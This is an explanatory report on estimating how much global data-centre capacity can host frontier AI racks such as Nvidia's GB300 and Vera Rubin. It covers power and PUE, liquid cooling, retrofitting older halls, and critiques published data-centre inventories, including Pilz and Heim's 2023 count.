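# How much of the world's data-centre capacity can host frontier AI chips, and how such estimates are built

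## The question and the units it is measured in

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses many computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. The industry measures data-centre capacity in megawatts (MW) of electrical power. Nvidia, the best-known maker of AI chips, sells its newest ones in racks that need liquid cooling and draw more than ten times the power of an ordinary server rack. Most existing data centres cannot host these racks without modification, and no official body tracks how much capacity can.

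Frontier AI chips are the newest generation in volume use: Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 and their successors, and the latest chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Estimates of how much of the world's data-centre capacity can host them differ partly because estimators measure different things.

### Why hosting capacity matters for forecasts of AI

Many forecasts of AI progress take computing power, or "compute", as their main input. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the pace of progress equals research productivity multiplied by the square root of research compute. Quadrupling research compute therefore doubles the pace at a given level of capability. If a quarter of the research chips had no electricity, progress would slow by about 13%.

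In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive that growth in AI agents' time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a given reliability. Under OpenAI's compute projection, agents reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. That delay rests on strong assumptions. The model assumes there will be no run of self-improvement through software alone, and the three describe their experimental support as limited.

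Chips add to compute only when they run. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast that chips could end up in inventory because he had no "warm shells" to plug them into, and that this was already his problem (TechRadar, *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*). He meant empty data-centre buildings with power and other infrastructure in place (Techzine, *Satya Nadella*). In October 2026, TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* relayed a Business Insider story, based on internal emails, that Amazon expected about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August and roughly $3 billion more each month after that. Some of its American sites lacked the power to switch them on, so Amazon put racks in warehouses. An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice". The dollar figures cover all the racks Amazon expected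 to receive, so they don't show how much of the stock was idle.

Chips and buildings become mismatched because data centres take longer to build than chips take to buy. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives lead times of about half a year for buying up to $1 billion of chips, one to two years for building a data centre, and two to three years for building a very large one. A company can therefore order chips well after it has fixed the design of the building meant to hold them.

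A teaching calculator from Stanford handles such mismatches with the rule that the supply of compute grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input. The rule is useful but slightly off for this purpose, because it compares growth rates rather than quantities. At any moment, the number of frontier chips in operation cannot exceed the number delivered or the number that suitable powered space can supply. While there is spare space, chip deliveries can outpace construction for a time without leaving chips idle. Once the space is full, additional chips cannot run until more becomes available.

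Industry figures disagree about which of the two is scarcer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for most of the leading designers, held an earnings call in January 2026. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the call that cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and now told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". Wei was repeating what his customers had told him, and they gain if TSMC builds more factories, whereas Nadella was describing his own sites. Both may well be right, since the shortage can differ between companies and from quarter to quarter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that limits on chip production are significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from scaling at current rates until 2030, provided investment continues. If so, buildings and power deserve at least as much attention as chip factories.

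### Chips, racks, halls and owners

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for AI work. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. *Compute at Scale*, a broad industry survey by Pilz and Heim (2023), describes a server as the smallest functional unit in a data centre, combining processors, memory and storage. Several servers share a rack, a cabinet that gives them power and a network connection. Racks stand in rows in a hall, a room with its own share of the building's power and cooling.

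The hall matters more than the building for this question, because an operator can install liquid cooling in one hall and leave the next unchanged. But published figures mostly describe whole data centres, and Pilz and Heim found people using "data centre" for both a single office room with a dozen servers and the vast complexes of large technology companies.

A chip count can be off by a factor of two if the reader mistakes its unit. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack contains 72 B200 GPUs, but a "GB200" is strictly a module with two of those GPUs, so the same rack holds 36 GB200s. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources that mention 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs, but its researchers check other sources each time to be sure.

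Data centres also differ in who owns them. In an enterprise data centre, a company or government runs its own building for its own hardware. In colocation, a specialist firm owns the building, power and cooling, and tenants install their machines in anything from a few racks to a whole floor. Hyperscalers such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta run very large data centres for their own services and, in most cases, for cloud customers. These categories overlap. Pilz and Heim count the hyperscalers' own buildings as enterprise, and an industry expert told them that Microsoft often rents colocation space when it enters a new region. In their rough estimate from 2023, 50 to 70% of all hardware is in enterprise data centres and the rest is in colocation.

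Ownership affects what outsiders can find out. Colocation firms have space to let and report it fairly systematically, whereas Pilz and Heim found that information on enterprise sites was rare. Even in colocation, knowledge is split between the landlord, who knows what a hall can supply, and the tenant, who knows which chips are in it.

### Facility power, IT power and PUE

Facility power is the power of the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. IT power is the part available to the computing equipment. The two are usually related by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy a facility consumes divided by the energy its IT equipment consumes over the same period. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the electricity reached the IT equipment. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average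 of 1.44 for data centres of 30 MW or more; Epoch AI cites both figures.

Capacity depends on the ratio at maximum load, which Epoch AI calls peak PUE and defines as total facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. It tends to be slightly higher than the ordinary PUE because cooling needs the most power on hot summer days. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. The computers' own demand also peaks during training runs, when thousands of chips work in step and produce short spikes far above average consumption. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) concludes that designers must size the infrastructure for those spikes. An annual average is therefore a poor guide to what a site can host. At Google's average PUE, a 100 MW site would seem to have 92 MW for its computers, but at a peak PUE of 1.2 it has 83 MW.

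Suppose that a site has 100 MW of facility power and a peak PUE of 1.25. Its IT power is 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80 MW. Suppose also that a rack of 72 frontier chips draws 132 kilowatts (kW), and add the 14% that Epoch AI allows for IT equipment outside the AI servers. Each rack then accounts for about 150 kW, and 80 MW supplies about 530 racks, or 38,000 chips. The same 80 MW would supply 10,000 ordinary racks at 8 kW each. The result shifts with the peak PUE:

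| Peak PUE of a 100 MW site | IT power | Frontier racks | Frontier chips | Ordinary racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83 MW | about 550 | about 40,000 | about 10,400 |
| 1.25 | 80 MW | about 530 | about 38,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.4 | 71 MW | about 475 | about 34,000 | about 8,900 |

Treating the 100 MW of facility power as IT power would give about 665 frontier racks, which is a quarter too many at a peak PUE of 1.25. The same error can affect a percentage if the capacity for frontier chips is measured in facility power and the world total in IT power.

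The example also shows why megawatts alone do not determine whether a site can host frontier chips. A hall laid out for ordinary racks supplies about 8 kW to each rack position, so it cannot power a frontier rack even though the site has enough electricity in total. One frontier rack needs the power of sixteen or seventeen such positions delivered to a single spot, along with a way to remove the heat.

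Megawatts also do not measure computing directly, because each generation of chips does more work with the same energy. Newer chips will therefore have a larger share of the world's AI compute than of the power that AI chips draw. To measure computing, analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (an earlier generation) with the same 8-bit performance. Epoch AI divides a site's total 8-bit operations per second by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the figure for one H100.

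### What "can host" means

A data centre may be running frontier chips today, able to host them today, or able to host them after building work. These are separate quantities, and mixing them causes much confusion.

*Capacity in use* is power that already supplies frontier AI chips. *Ready capacity* is power that could supply them now, whether or not any are there, so it includes all the capacity in use. A ready hall needs the right equipment and a live electricity supply, so a finished, liquid-cooled hall still waiting for its grid connection does not qualify. Such waits are fairly common; *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* notes that grid connections and transformers often limit a facility's size before any hardware arrives. *Convertible capacity* is power that could supply frontier chips after a retrofit.

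The site with 80 MW of IT power might run frontier racks on 20 MW and have another 20 MW in an empty liquid-cooled hall, 30 MW in older halls that could be refitted, and 10 MW in rooms that no one could sensibly convert. Its capacity in use would be 20 MW, its ready capacity 40 MW (including the 20 MW in use) and its convertible capacity 30 MW. A fair estimate of the share that can host frontier chips could therefore be 25% (capacity in use), 50% (ready capacity) or nearly 88% (ready plus convertible capacity).

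Convertible capacity is the least well defined of these quantities because it depends on how much money and time one allows for the work. Capacity in use is better defined, but chip sales do not measure it directly because they include hardware that uses no data-centre power, such as the racks in Amazon's warehouses.

### Shares of sites, shares of power

A percentage of data centres (a site-weighted share) can differ greatly from a percentage of their total power (a capacity-weighted share), because data centres vary so much in size. Traditional ones use 10 to 25 MW and hyperscale AI centres can exceed 100 MW, according to the International Energy Agency's *Artificial intelligence*. If nine data centres of 10 MW cannot host frontier chips and one of 110 MW can, then 10% of the sites can host them, with 55% of the total power.

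A site-weighted figure can also be too high. If an operator has fitted liquid cooling in one hall out of ten, a survey that asks whether the site has liquid cooling will count the whole site. The error therefore has no consistent direction. Converting the figure into a share of power, which is the measure relevant to forecasts of compute, takes separate information about how large the sites are and how much of each one qualifies.

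The label "AI data centre" causes a similar problem, since it covers many buildings that could not house the newest racks. Pilz and Heim found in 2023 that the industry had no agreed way of separating AI data centres from others. An Nvidia server of that period held eight H100s and drew 10.2 kW, so an operator short of power or cooling in one spot could spread the servers out, one to a rack. Some AI hardware still goes into ordinary buildings. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) reports that the chip company SambaNova sells air-cooled racks for inference (running finished models for users) to existing telecom and colocation sites. Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside, can house tens of thousands of its own Trainium chips, though Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as power densities rise. A count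 of AI data centres includes all of these, so it gives a loose upper bound on the capacity in use for frontier chips. It gives no upper bound on ready capacity, because it can miss suitable halls that are empty or full of other equipment.

There is no official count, so estimators work from several kinds of partial evidence. Engineering specifications show what a frontier rack requires of a building, and inventories of data centres provide the world total for comparison. Operator surveys cover rack density (the power drawn by one rack) and liquid cooling, usually site by site. Estimators can also use sales records to estimate capacity in use. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips sold by their thermal design power, the most a chip is rated to draw in sustained use, and adds an allowance for everything else on the site. Satellite images and building permits show cooling units, generators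 and substations at particular sites, sometimes before the chips arrive. Company statements and orders for cooling equipment can indicate halls that are ready or soon will be, and forecasts cover buildings not yet built.

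## What current AI racks need from a building, and which buildings can be converted

Before the GB200, an operator could fit Nvidia's best AI server into a fairly ordinary hall. That server, the eight-GPU DGX H100, weighs 130 kg and needs only air cooling. The standard layout in Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* puts four in a rack, for a total of 40.8 kW, but Nvidia also allows two or one. Thirty-two servers therefore take up 8 racks at four per rack, or 32 racks at one per rack.

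The newest racks remove most of that choice. A GB200 or GB300 NVL72 rack links 72 GPUs with copper cables so that they work almost like one large processor. Copper carries such fast signals only a short distance, so the GPUs have to sit close together, which leaves no room for the tall heat sinks that air cooling needs. A DGX H100 uses eight units of rack height for eight GPUs, while a GB300 tray fits four GPUs into one unit.

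### Power, heat and weight of each generation

A GB200 NVL72 rack draws about 120 kW according to Nvidia's *Hardware*, and 132 kW in the version sold by the server maker HPE. In HPE's version, liquid carries away 115 kW of heat and the other 17 kW goes into the room's air. For the GB300, HPE lists the same 132 kW with peaks of about 155 kW, and advises customers to install power rails that can supply 192 kW. Lenovo lists 135 kW with the same peak. Liquid removes about 90% of the heat according to Lenovo's product guide, and about 87% according to another Lenovo page (118 kW into liquid and 18 kW into air).

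Liquid cooling leaves 17 or 18 kW of each rack's heat for air to remove. That is more than twice the total heat from an ordinary 8 kW rack, so a hall for these racks needs strong air cooling as well as liquid cooling.

The next rack in the series, Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 GPUs. The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* reports that customers are already receiving it. Nvidia gives its thermal design power as 227 kW at the highest power setting, about 70% more than a GB300 rack. According to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the Rubin generation has no fans, and liquid removes all the heat.

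Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, from August 2026, gives a higher figure of 330 kW for Vera Rubin, and 198 kW for an earlier rack design. These are probably ratings of the power shelves, the equipment in each rack that converts the building's alternating current (AC) to direct current (DC). Six of the 33 kW shelves in a GB300 rack supply exactly 198 kW. Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a 110 kW shelf, and GIGABYTE puts four of them in a rack that draws up to 240 kW. Three would supply 330 kW, with the fourth as a spare.

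Nvidia's planned Kyber rack would use much more power, up to 600 kW per rack, with shipments planned for the second half of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*.

| System | Power per GPU | Power per rack | Heat removed by liquid | Weight | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100, four per rack | 700 W | 40.8 kW | none | 520 kg plus the rack | 200–240 V AC |
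| GB200 NVL72 | up to 1,200 W | 120–132 kW | about 87% | about 1,500 kg | 346–480 V AC |
| GB300 NVL72 | 1,100–1,400 W | 132–135 kW | 87–90% | about 1,500 kg | 346–480 V AC |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | up to 1,800 W | 227 kW | 100% | nearly 2 tons | 346–480 V AC |
| Kyber (planned) | – | up to 600 kW | – | – | 800 V DC |

Power figures for individual GPUs are less certain than those for whole racks. Lenovo lists 1,100 W for the GB300's GPUs, whereas the consultancy IntuitionLabs gives a range up to 1,400 W. The 1,800 W figure for Rubin comes from a Morgan Stanley report that TechRadar cited.

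Google and Amazon design their own chips and racks. Google's Ironwood TPU, introduced in 2025, needs liquid cooling. Google says a group of 9,216 Ironwood chips uses nearly 10 MW, or about 1.1 kW per chip. Amazon designed its Trainium2 servers for air cooling, which is why its standard buildings can hold so many of them.

### Why air runs out

The heat a stream of air or water carries away each second equals its density × its specific heat × its flow rate × its rise in temperature. A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kg, and warming a kilogram of air by 1°C takes about 1.005 kilojoules. If the air warms by 15°C as it passes through a 132 kW rack, the rack needs 132 ÷ (1.2 × 1.005 × 15), or about 7.3, cubic metres of air a second.

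HPE's GB300 rack is 0.6 m wide and 2.5 m high. If the air needed to cool a 132 kW rack of that size were spread evenly over its whole front, it would move at nearly 5 metres a second, compared with 0.3 for an 8 kW rack. Fan power grows roughly with the cube of the flow, so moving twice the air through the same openings takes about eight times the power. Nvidia's planning figure for the H100 is more cautious, at 4.4 cubic metres a minute per kilowatt, which corresponds to a temperature rise of about 11°C. At that rate, a 132 kW rack would need almost 10 cubic metres of air a second.

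Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. If the water warms by 10°C, removing 132 kW of heat takes 132 ÷ (4.18 × 10) = 3.2 kg of water a second, or about 190 litres a minute, which fits through a pipe a few centimetres wide. Nvidia's design rule of at least 1.5 litres a minute per kilowatt gives a similar figure, 198 litres a minute. By the same rule, a Vera Rubin rack needs 340 litres a minute.

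### How liquid carries the heat outside

The heat passes through two separate loops of liquid on its way out of the building.

Liquid cooling starts at the cold plate, a metal block that sits directly on the chip. Coolant flows through narrow channels in the block and picks up the heat. In Nvidia's Rubin racks, the coolant is three-quarters water and one-quarter propylene glycol, and it can enter at 45°C and leave at about 55°C. Vertical pipes at the back of the rack, called manifolds, carry coolant to and from every tray. Each tray connects through self-sealing couplings, so a technician can remove a tray without draining the rack.

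The warm coolant then flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger that transfers the heat to the building's water loop without mixing the two liquids. Keeping the loops separate protects the narrow channels from dirt and limits how much liquid a leak can release. HPE's CDU stands in the row with the racks, removes 1.3 MW of heat and serves at most eight GB300 racks.

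The building's loop carries the heat to equipment outdoors. This can be a dry cooler (a large radiator with fans), a cooling tower that evaporates water, or a chiller, which works like a refrigerator and uses far more electricity. The equipment a site needs depends on the coolant temperature and the weather. GIGABYTE's CDU needs a 4°C difference between its loops, so to deliver coolant at 45°C it must receive water at 41°C or below. A dry cooler can supply that whenever the outdoor air is a few degrees below 41°C. Nvidia expects a site in Ireland to need additional cooling only in the hottest part of the year, and one in Arizona to need it for much of the year.

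Conversion is easier because these racks can use warm coolant. Many older data centres have chillers that supply water far colder than the racks require, so the difficulty is usually getting enough water to the racks rather than making it cold enough.

### What limits a conversion

Suppose an old hall has 500 rack positions at 8 kW each, or 4 MW of IT power. At the earlier example's 150 kW per rack, which includes networking and other equipment, that is enough for about 26 GB300 racks. The hall would hold about 1,900 frontier GPUs, and most of its floor would be empty. Its total power and heat would be the same as before, but concentrated in a few places.

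The grid connection is the slowest thing to change and the main reason to convert an old site, since the owner already has it. A conversion that stays within the connection's existing limit doesn't need to change it. But AI racks strain the connection more, because their power demand swings quickly. Nvidia's reference design places batteries between the computers and the grid to absorb the swings, and an old site might need them too.

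**Distribution to the rack.** Each of the eight power shelves in HPE's GB300 rack has its own 60-amp feed at 400 or 480 volts. According to Nvidia, half the shelves in a GB200 rack are spare so that the rack keeps running if one of its two supplies fails, and the building has to provide both. Many American halls distribute 208 volts, which is too low for these shelves. Installing new cables and overhead rails is routine work for an electrician. Transformers, switchgear and backup power cost much more, and the owner can keep them only if they deliver the right voltage and can send most of the hall's power to a few rows.

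**Cooling plant.** A hall with chilled water already has much of the outdoor equipment it needs, so the owner adds coolant distribution units (CDUs) and connects them to the existing loop. A hall that cools its servers with outside air may have no water loop, in which case the owner has to build the whole system, from the CDUs to the outdoor equipment.

Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications* for the H100 requires batteries and generators behind all the power feeds. Nvidia's newer reference design has no battery backup for the cooling plant on the GPU side and relies on the cold water already in the pipes until generators start. If the pumps keep running, 190 litres of water per rack takes about one minute to warm by 10°C. An old building with short, thin pipes holds little cold water in reserve.

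**Pipework.** HPE and Lenovo both offer manifolds that connect from above or below, so pipes can run overhead or under a raised floor. The materials are cheap compared with the computers. Installation is much simpler in an empty hall than in one full of running servers, where a leak could ruin a tenant's equipment.

**Floor load.** Introl's *GB200 NVL72 Deployment* puts the load of a GB200 rack at 1,875 kg per square metre and the capacity of a standard raised floor at 1,000 kg. HPE's weight and dimensions for the rack, 1,500 kg on 0.64 square metres, imply a load of about 2,300 kg per square metre. Vera Rubin racks weigh nearly two tons, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance-Per-Watt*. Steel plates can spread the load on a raised floor, and a concrete slab on the ground can usually carry it. Strengthening a building's structure to hold racks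 on upper storeys is rarely worth the money. At 2.5 m, the rack is also too tall for many doors and lifts.

**Space for networking.** In Nvidia's H100 design, InfiniBand cables (the fast links between servers) can be at most 50 m long, and in its newer campus design the fibre between halls can be at most 500 m long. A few converted rows at opposite ends of an old site may therefore be too far apart to work as one cluster. They could still handle inference, which needs fewer GPUs working together.

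Ground-floor halls with chilled water and a modern electrical system are the best candidates for conversion, and upper floors cooled with outside air are the worst. Facility inventories rarely record these features, which is one reason estimates of convertible capacity vary so widely.

### The case for using old halls

The simplest way to use an old hall is to buy a version of the chip that needs no liquid cooling. Supermicro, a server maker, sells its Blackwell systems (the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300) with either air or liquid cooling. IntuitionLabs lists the B200 GPU at 1,000 W with air cooling and 1,200 W with liquid, and Nvidia's air-cooled eight-GPU B200 server at about 14.3 kW. Nine of these servers hold 72 GPUs and draw 129 kW, about as much as a GB200 rack, but the operator can spread them over nine racks. A rack position with 15 or 20 kW can power one server, but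 8 kW is not enough.

A buyer of air-cooled servers gives up the fast link between all 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack, because only the eight GPUs in each server share one. This matters a great deal for the largest models but little for smaller ones. It also affects estimates, because a hall full of air-cooled B200 servers counts as hosting frontier chips under one reasonable definition but not under another that requires an NVL72 rack. The air-cooled option seems to be going away, since Nvidia describes the whole Rubin generation as liquid-cooled.

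Rear-door and in-row heat exchangers help cool denser racks of air-cooled servers. A rear door contains a coil carrying cold water, which cools the hot air as it leaves the rack, and an in-row unit does the same from beside the rack. Both reduce the load on the room's air conditioning, but air still has to carry the heat off each chip, so they cannot replace cold plates in an NVL72 rack. They can still remove the smaller share of heat that the liquid does not absorb. HPE offers its GB300 rack with a rear door that can remove this remaining 17 or 18 kW.

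With liquid-to-air units, operators can use cold plates in a hall that has no water supply. The coolant runs in a closed loop between the chips and a large radiator nearby, and fans blow the heat into the room. Supermicro (2025) lists units of 180 and 240 kW for buildings without a cooling tower or water supply, and either is large enough for one GB200 rack.

The hyperscalers have built their own cooling units for liquid-cooled racks. Microsoft's existing data centres had no provision for large liquid chillers, so when it introduced its Maia 100 chip in 2023, it also showed a "sidekick", a radiator cabinet that stands beside the rack. Amazon announced an in-row heat exchanger for GB200 racks in 2025, after its engineers had considered new liquid-cooled buildings and concluded that they would take too long. Meta's Catalina system splits 72 GPUs between two racks and places four cabinets of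 air-assisted liquid cooling next to them.

A liquid-to-air unit moves heat from the chip to the room, where the air conditioning still has to remove all of it. That may be possible in the 4 MW hall, since the total heat is unchanged. At six positions for every 72 GPUs, as in Catalina, 26 sets would take up about 156 of the 500 positions. Old halls have plenty of floor space for this. The three companies' willingness to design such equipment is good evidence that conversion works on a large scale, at least for owners who control the building, the servers and the software. A colocation landlord with forty tenants in a hall is in a weaker position.

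### What conversion costs

Operators rarely publish what a conversion cost or how long it took, so most available prices are for equipment. The Morgan Stanley report relayed by TechRadar puts the liquid-cooling parts in a GB300 rack at $49,860 and those in a Vera Rubin rack at $55,710. The second amount is about 12% higher, though TechRadar calls it a 17% increase. At 132 kW per GB300 rack and 227 kW per Vera Rubin rack, the parts cost roughly $380,000 and $245,000 per megawatt, respectively.

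These sums are a poor guide to the price of a retrofit, because the buyer pays for the same cold plates in a new building. The extra cost of converting an old one comes from CDUs, pipes, electrical work and strengthened floors, which differ from site to site, and from the income the owner loses while the hall is shut. Closing a full 4 MW hall for six months loses 2 megawatt-years of use, though nothing is lost if the hall would have been empty anyway.

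The best-known case of an owner choosing to start again is Meta, which in 2022 cancelled several data-centre projects to move to a new design. It wrote off $1.34 billion of data-centre assets, about 4% of its capital spending that year. In February 2023 it lowered its planned spending for the year from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion and told investors that the new design would cost less and support both AI and other work.

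The write-off is strong evidence that a building designed for ordinary servers can be the wrong starting point for AI, but weaker evidence about finished halls. Meta was cutting costs throughout the company at the time, and an owner can abandon a half-built project without moving any running servers. Meta's later work on Catalina suggests that converting its existing buildings was worthwhile. Both decisions make sense if conversion is worthwhile only for halls that are already built.

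### The moving threshold

In 2023, a hall with good air cooling and 40 kW per rack was among the best available, because it could support four DGX H100 servers in every rack. A GB300 rack needs liquid cooling and more than three times that power, and a Vera Rubin rack needs more than five times that power.

A building with liquid cooling may not be able to host later generations of racks. Nvidia says in a datasheet that Vera Rubin racks drop "seamlessly into existing liquid-cooled data centers", which is partly true. Nvidia has kept the same general rack design. DataCenterNews reports that the Vera Rubin reference design from Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, specifies 480 volts AC and coolant at 45°C, and GB300 racks accept both.

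The quantities have changed, though. An operator who followed HPE's advice for the GB300 has power rails for 192 kW per rack, but a Vera Rubin rack at its highest setting needs 227 kW. A 1.3 MW CDU that served eight GB300 racks can serve only five Vera Rubin racks. The cables need replacing as well, because Flex's power shelf takes a feed of up to 96 amps, compared with 60 amps for each of HPE's GB300 shelves.

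| Hall as built | DGX H100 servers | GB300 rack | Vera Rubin rack | Kyber rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kW per rack, air | only by combining positions | after conversion | after conversion | new power system and cooling |
| 40 kW per rack, air | four per rack | after conversion | after conversion | new power system and cooling |
| 192 kW per rack, liquid, one 1.3 MW CDU per eight racks | yes, with enough air cooling | yes | new feeds, and five per CDU | new power system and cooling |

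Operators can lower the threshold somewhat by limiting the chips' power. Nvidia sells software that shifts power between racks as demand changes, and claims that it lets a site hold up to 40% more GPUs within the same power limit. That best case assumes 45°C cooling and a suitable mix of work, and the gain is smaller for training than for inference. Nvidia also advises operators to size the cables and cooling at each rack for the highest power setting, so the software saves power across the site but doesn't make up for cables that are too thin in a given row.

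This makes it harder to convert megawatts into racks. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allow 5 MW for 16 racks, or 312 kW per rack including the equipment around it. Nvidia's example of a 250 MW site has 1,536 racks on 240 MW of computing and mechanical load, or 156 kW per rack. Nvidia doesn't say which rack the example uses, and the figure would fit either GB300 racks or Vera Rubin racks running well below their maximum. Dividing a site's power by a single figure per rack could therefore give a rack count that is wrong by a factor of two.

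Ready capacity can also shrink when the standard rack changes, even if the buildings don't. A hall that is ready for the GB300 may not be ready for Vera Rubin, though its existing racks will keep working. Any estimate of ready capacity therefore needs to include its date and the rack it is based on.

Kyber would raise the threshold again and switch the supply to 800-volt direct current. Present racks distribute power internally at about 50 volts. Delivering 600 kW takes 12,000 amps at that voltage, but 750 amps at 800 volts. Lower current allows thinner conductors and wastes less energy as heat. Nvidia calculates that a 1 MW rack at 54 volts would need up to 200 kg of copper rails, and power shelves that could fill 64 units of rack height, more than the 48 units in an entire GB300 rack.

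For existing buildings, Nvidia proposes a separate power rack, due in the second half of 2026, that takes in AC and supplies 800 volts DC to the racks beside it. Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* says this requires "no changes to the building's electrical system". That may be true of the voltage, but the building still has to deliver 600 kW to one Kyber rack, as much as 75 ordinary racks use, and remove the heat. Nvidia plans a larger unit for 2027 that supplies up to 2 MW per row, enough for only three Kyber racks.

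Owners may have longer to prepare than Nvidia's schedule suggests. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported that problems with a large circuit board inside the Kyber rack had delayed it to 2028, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*. Nvidia denied this and said its plans were unchanged, according to Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*. If SemiAnalysis is right, halls that can supply 227 kW per rack will stay at the frontier for about another year.

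## Counting data centres and adding up their capacity

Calculating a percentage of the world's data-centre capacity requires an estimate of the total, and most of these estimates come from firms that sell market research or property advice. Each firm keeps a list of data centres with their location, owner and size in megawatts, and fills gaps in it with assumptions.

### Building an inventory

Some owners' data centres are much easier to count than others. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) describes the three methods used to estimate total world capacity. For hyperscalers, Synergy's analysts study the sites and operations of the major cloud and internet companies. For colocation, they follow more than 320 companies every quarter. For data centres that ordinary companies run for themselves, they use sales of data-centre hardware.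 Synergy puts these on-premises sites at 32% of world capacity, so it infers nearly a third of its total from hardware sales rather than counting buildings.

Other firms rely more on research into individual sites. DC Byte's *2025 Data Centre Industry Review* (2025) counts more than 8,000 developments in the firm's database. Some inventories include sites that don't exist yet, so the status of each one matters. The glossary in DC Byte's *Global Data Centre Index* (2024) defines live capacity as operational IT power "whether it is let or not". DC Byte also uses "qualified capacity" for the sum of live capacity, committed capacity and capacity under construction, so that figure includes unfinished buildings.

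According to the same glossary, a hall may have enough electricity for more servers than its stated IT power covers, but the extra servers would overheat. Stated megawatts therefore account for the cooling of the hall as a whole, but not for how much heat it can remove from a single rack.

When an operator publishes no figure in megawatts, an estimator can use floor area instead. Pilz and Heim found this unreliable because a published area may cover the whole campus, the buildings, or only the space for hardware. *National data centre development pipelines 2Q 2026* (Attwood, 2026) avoids the confusion by listing separate total and IT figures for both floor space and power, for more than 95 countries outside the Americas.

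### Pilz and Heim's count in 2023

Pilz and Heim made the first detailed attempt to count data centres with AI in mind. They gave ranges that they thought 70% likely to contain the true number.

| Capacity of the data centre | Number worldwide, 70% range | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | – |
| Above 10 MW | 335–1,325 | about 500 |
| Above 100 MW | 110–225 | 140 |

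To estimate the total number of data centres, Pilz and Heim compared published counts. Statista listed just under 5,000 data centres of all kinds. Datacenters.com listed about 2,200 colocation sites, and 451 Research listed more than 8,500. Pilz and Heim scaled these two counts up to 5,500 and 21,250 by assuming that 40% of all data centres are colocation sites. But 40% is their estimate of colocation's share of hardware. They also write that most enterprise data centres are about a tenth of the size of a colocation site, so colocation's share of sites should be well below 40%. The true count would then be higher, unless many of the small sites fall below 0.1 MW.

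Their estimate for sites above 100 MW began with the data centres that four American companies reported.

| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Add the sites of Meta (17), Google (24), Amazon (29) and Microsoft (14) | +84 | 84 |
| Assume that 80% of them exceed 100 MW | −17 | 67 |
| Assume that China has half as many | +33 | about 100 |
| Add Apple, Oracle, other companies and colocation sites | +40 | 140 |

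Pilz and Heim calculated a size only for Meta's sites. Meta said it had added 6,400 MW of generation to the grid. If this was renewable power that produced a third of its maximum on average, it supplied about 2,100 MW, or an average of 124 MW for each of the 17 sites. Pilz and Heim treated this as a lower bound, since Meta probably bought most of its electricity from existing power stations. However, a few very large campuses could raise the average while many sites stayed below 100 MW. They assumed that Google's sites were a similar size. Amazon's 29 sites came from a compliance certificate that labelled each one "Data center location", and Pilz and Heim guessed that these were the company's largest. They made the same guess about Microsoft's 14 sites.

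The figure for China was also a guess, because their sources mostly covered the United States and Europe. Later estimates are both above and below it. According to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025), the United States had 54% of the world's hyperscale capacity at the end of 2024 and China had about 15%, a little over a quarter as much. The ratio of China's share to the United States' is higher for electricity use, for which Qu, Shi and colleagues cite IEA figures of about 45% for the United States and 25% for China in *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026).

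The last 40 sites have the least support. Pilz and Heim named Apple and Oracle as likely owners and mentioned "scattered reports" of others, but gave no list.

They then checked the result against the average power use of the world's data centres, about 45 GW. They thought it unlikely that sites with capacities above 100 MW used more than half of this, or 22.5 GW. If these sites had an average capacity of 200 MW and ran at half of it, they used an average of 100 MW each, so there could be at most 225 of them. Their range also ends at 225, which suggests that they took the upper limit from this check.

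The check is flawed because its 45 GW total includes about 15 GW used for cryptocurrency mining, according to one of the paper's own footnotes. Excluding mining lowers the limit from 225 sites to 150, barely above the paper's central estimate of 140. The other inputs are guesses too. If the average site is 150 MW instead of 200 MW, the original limit rises from 225 to 300. The check could have exposed an estimate that was far too high, but it is too imprecise to confirm one.

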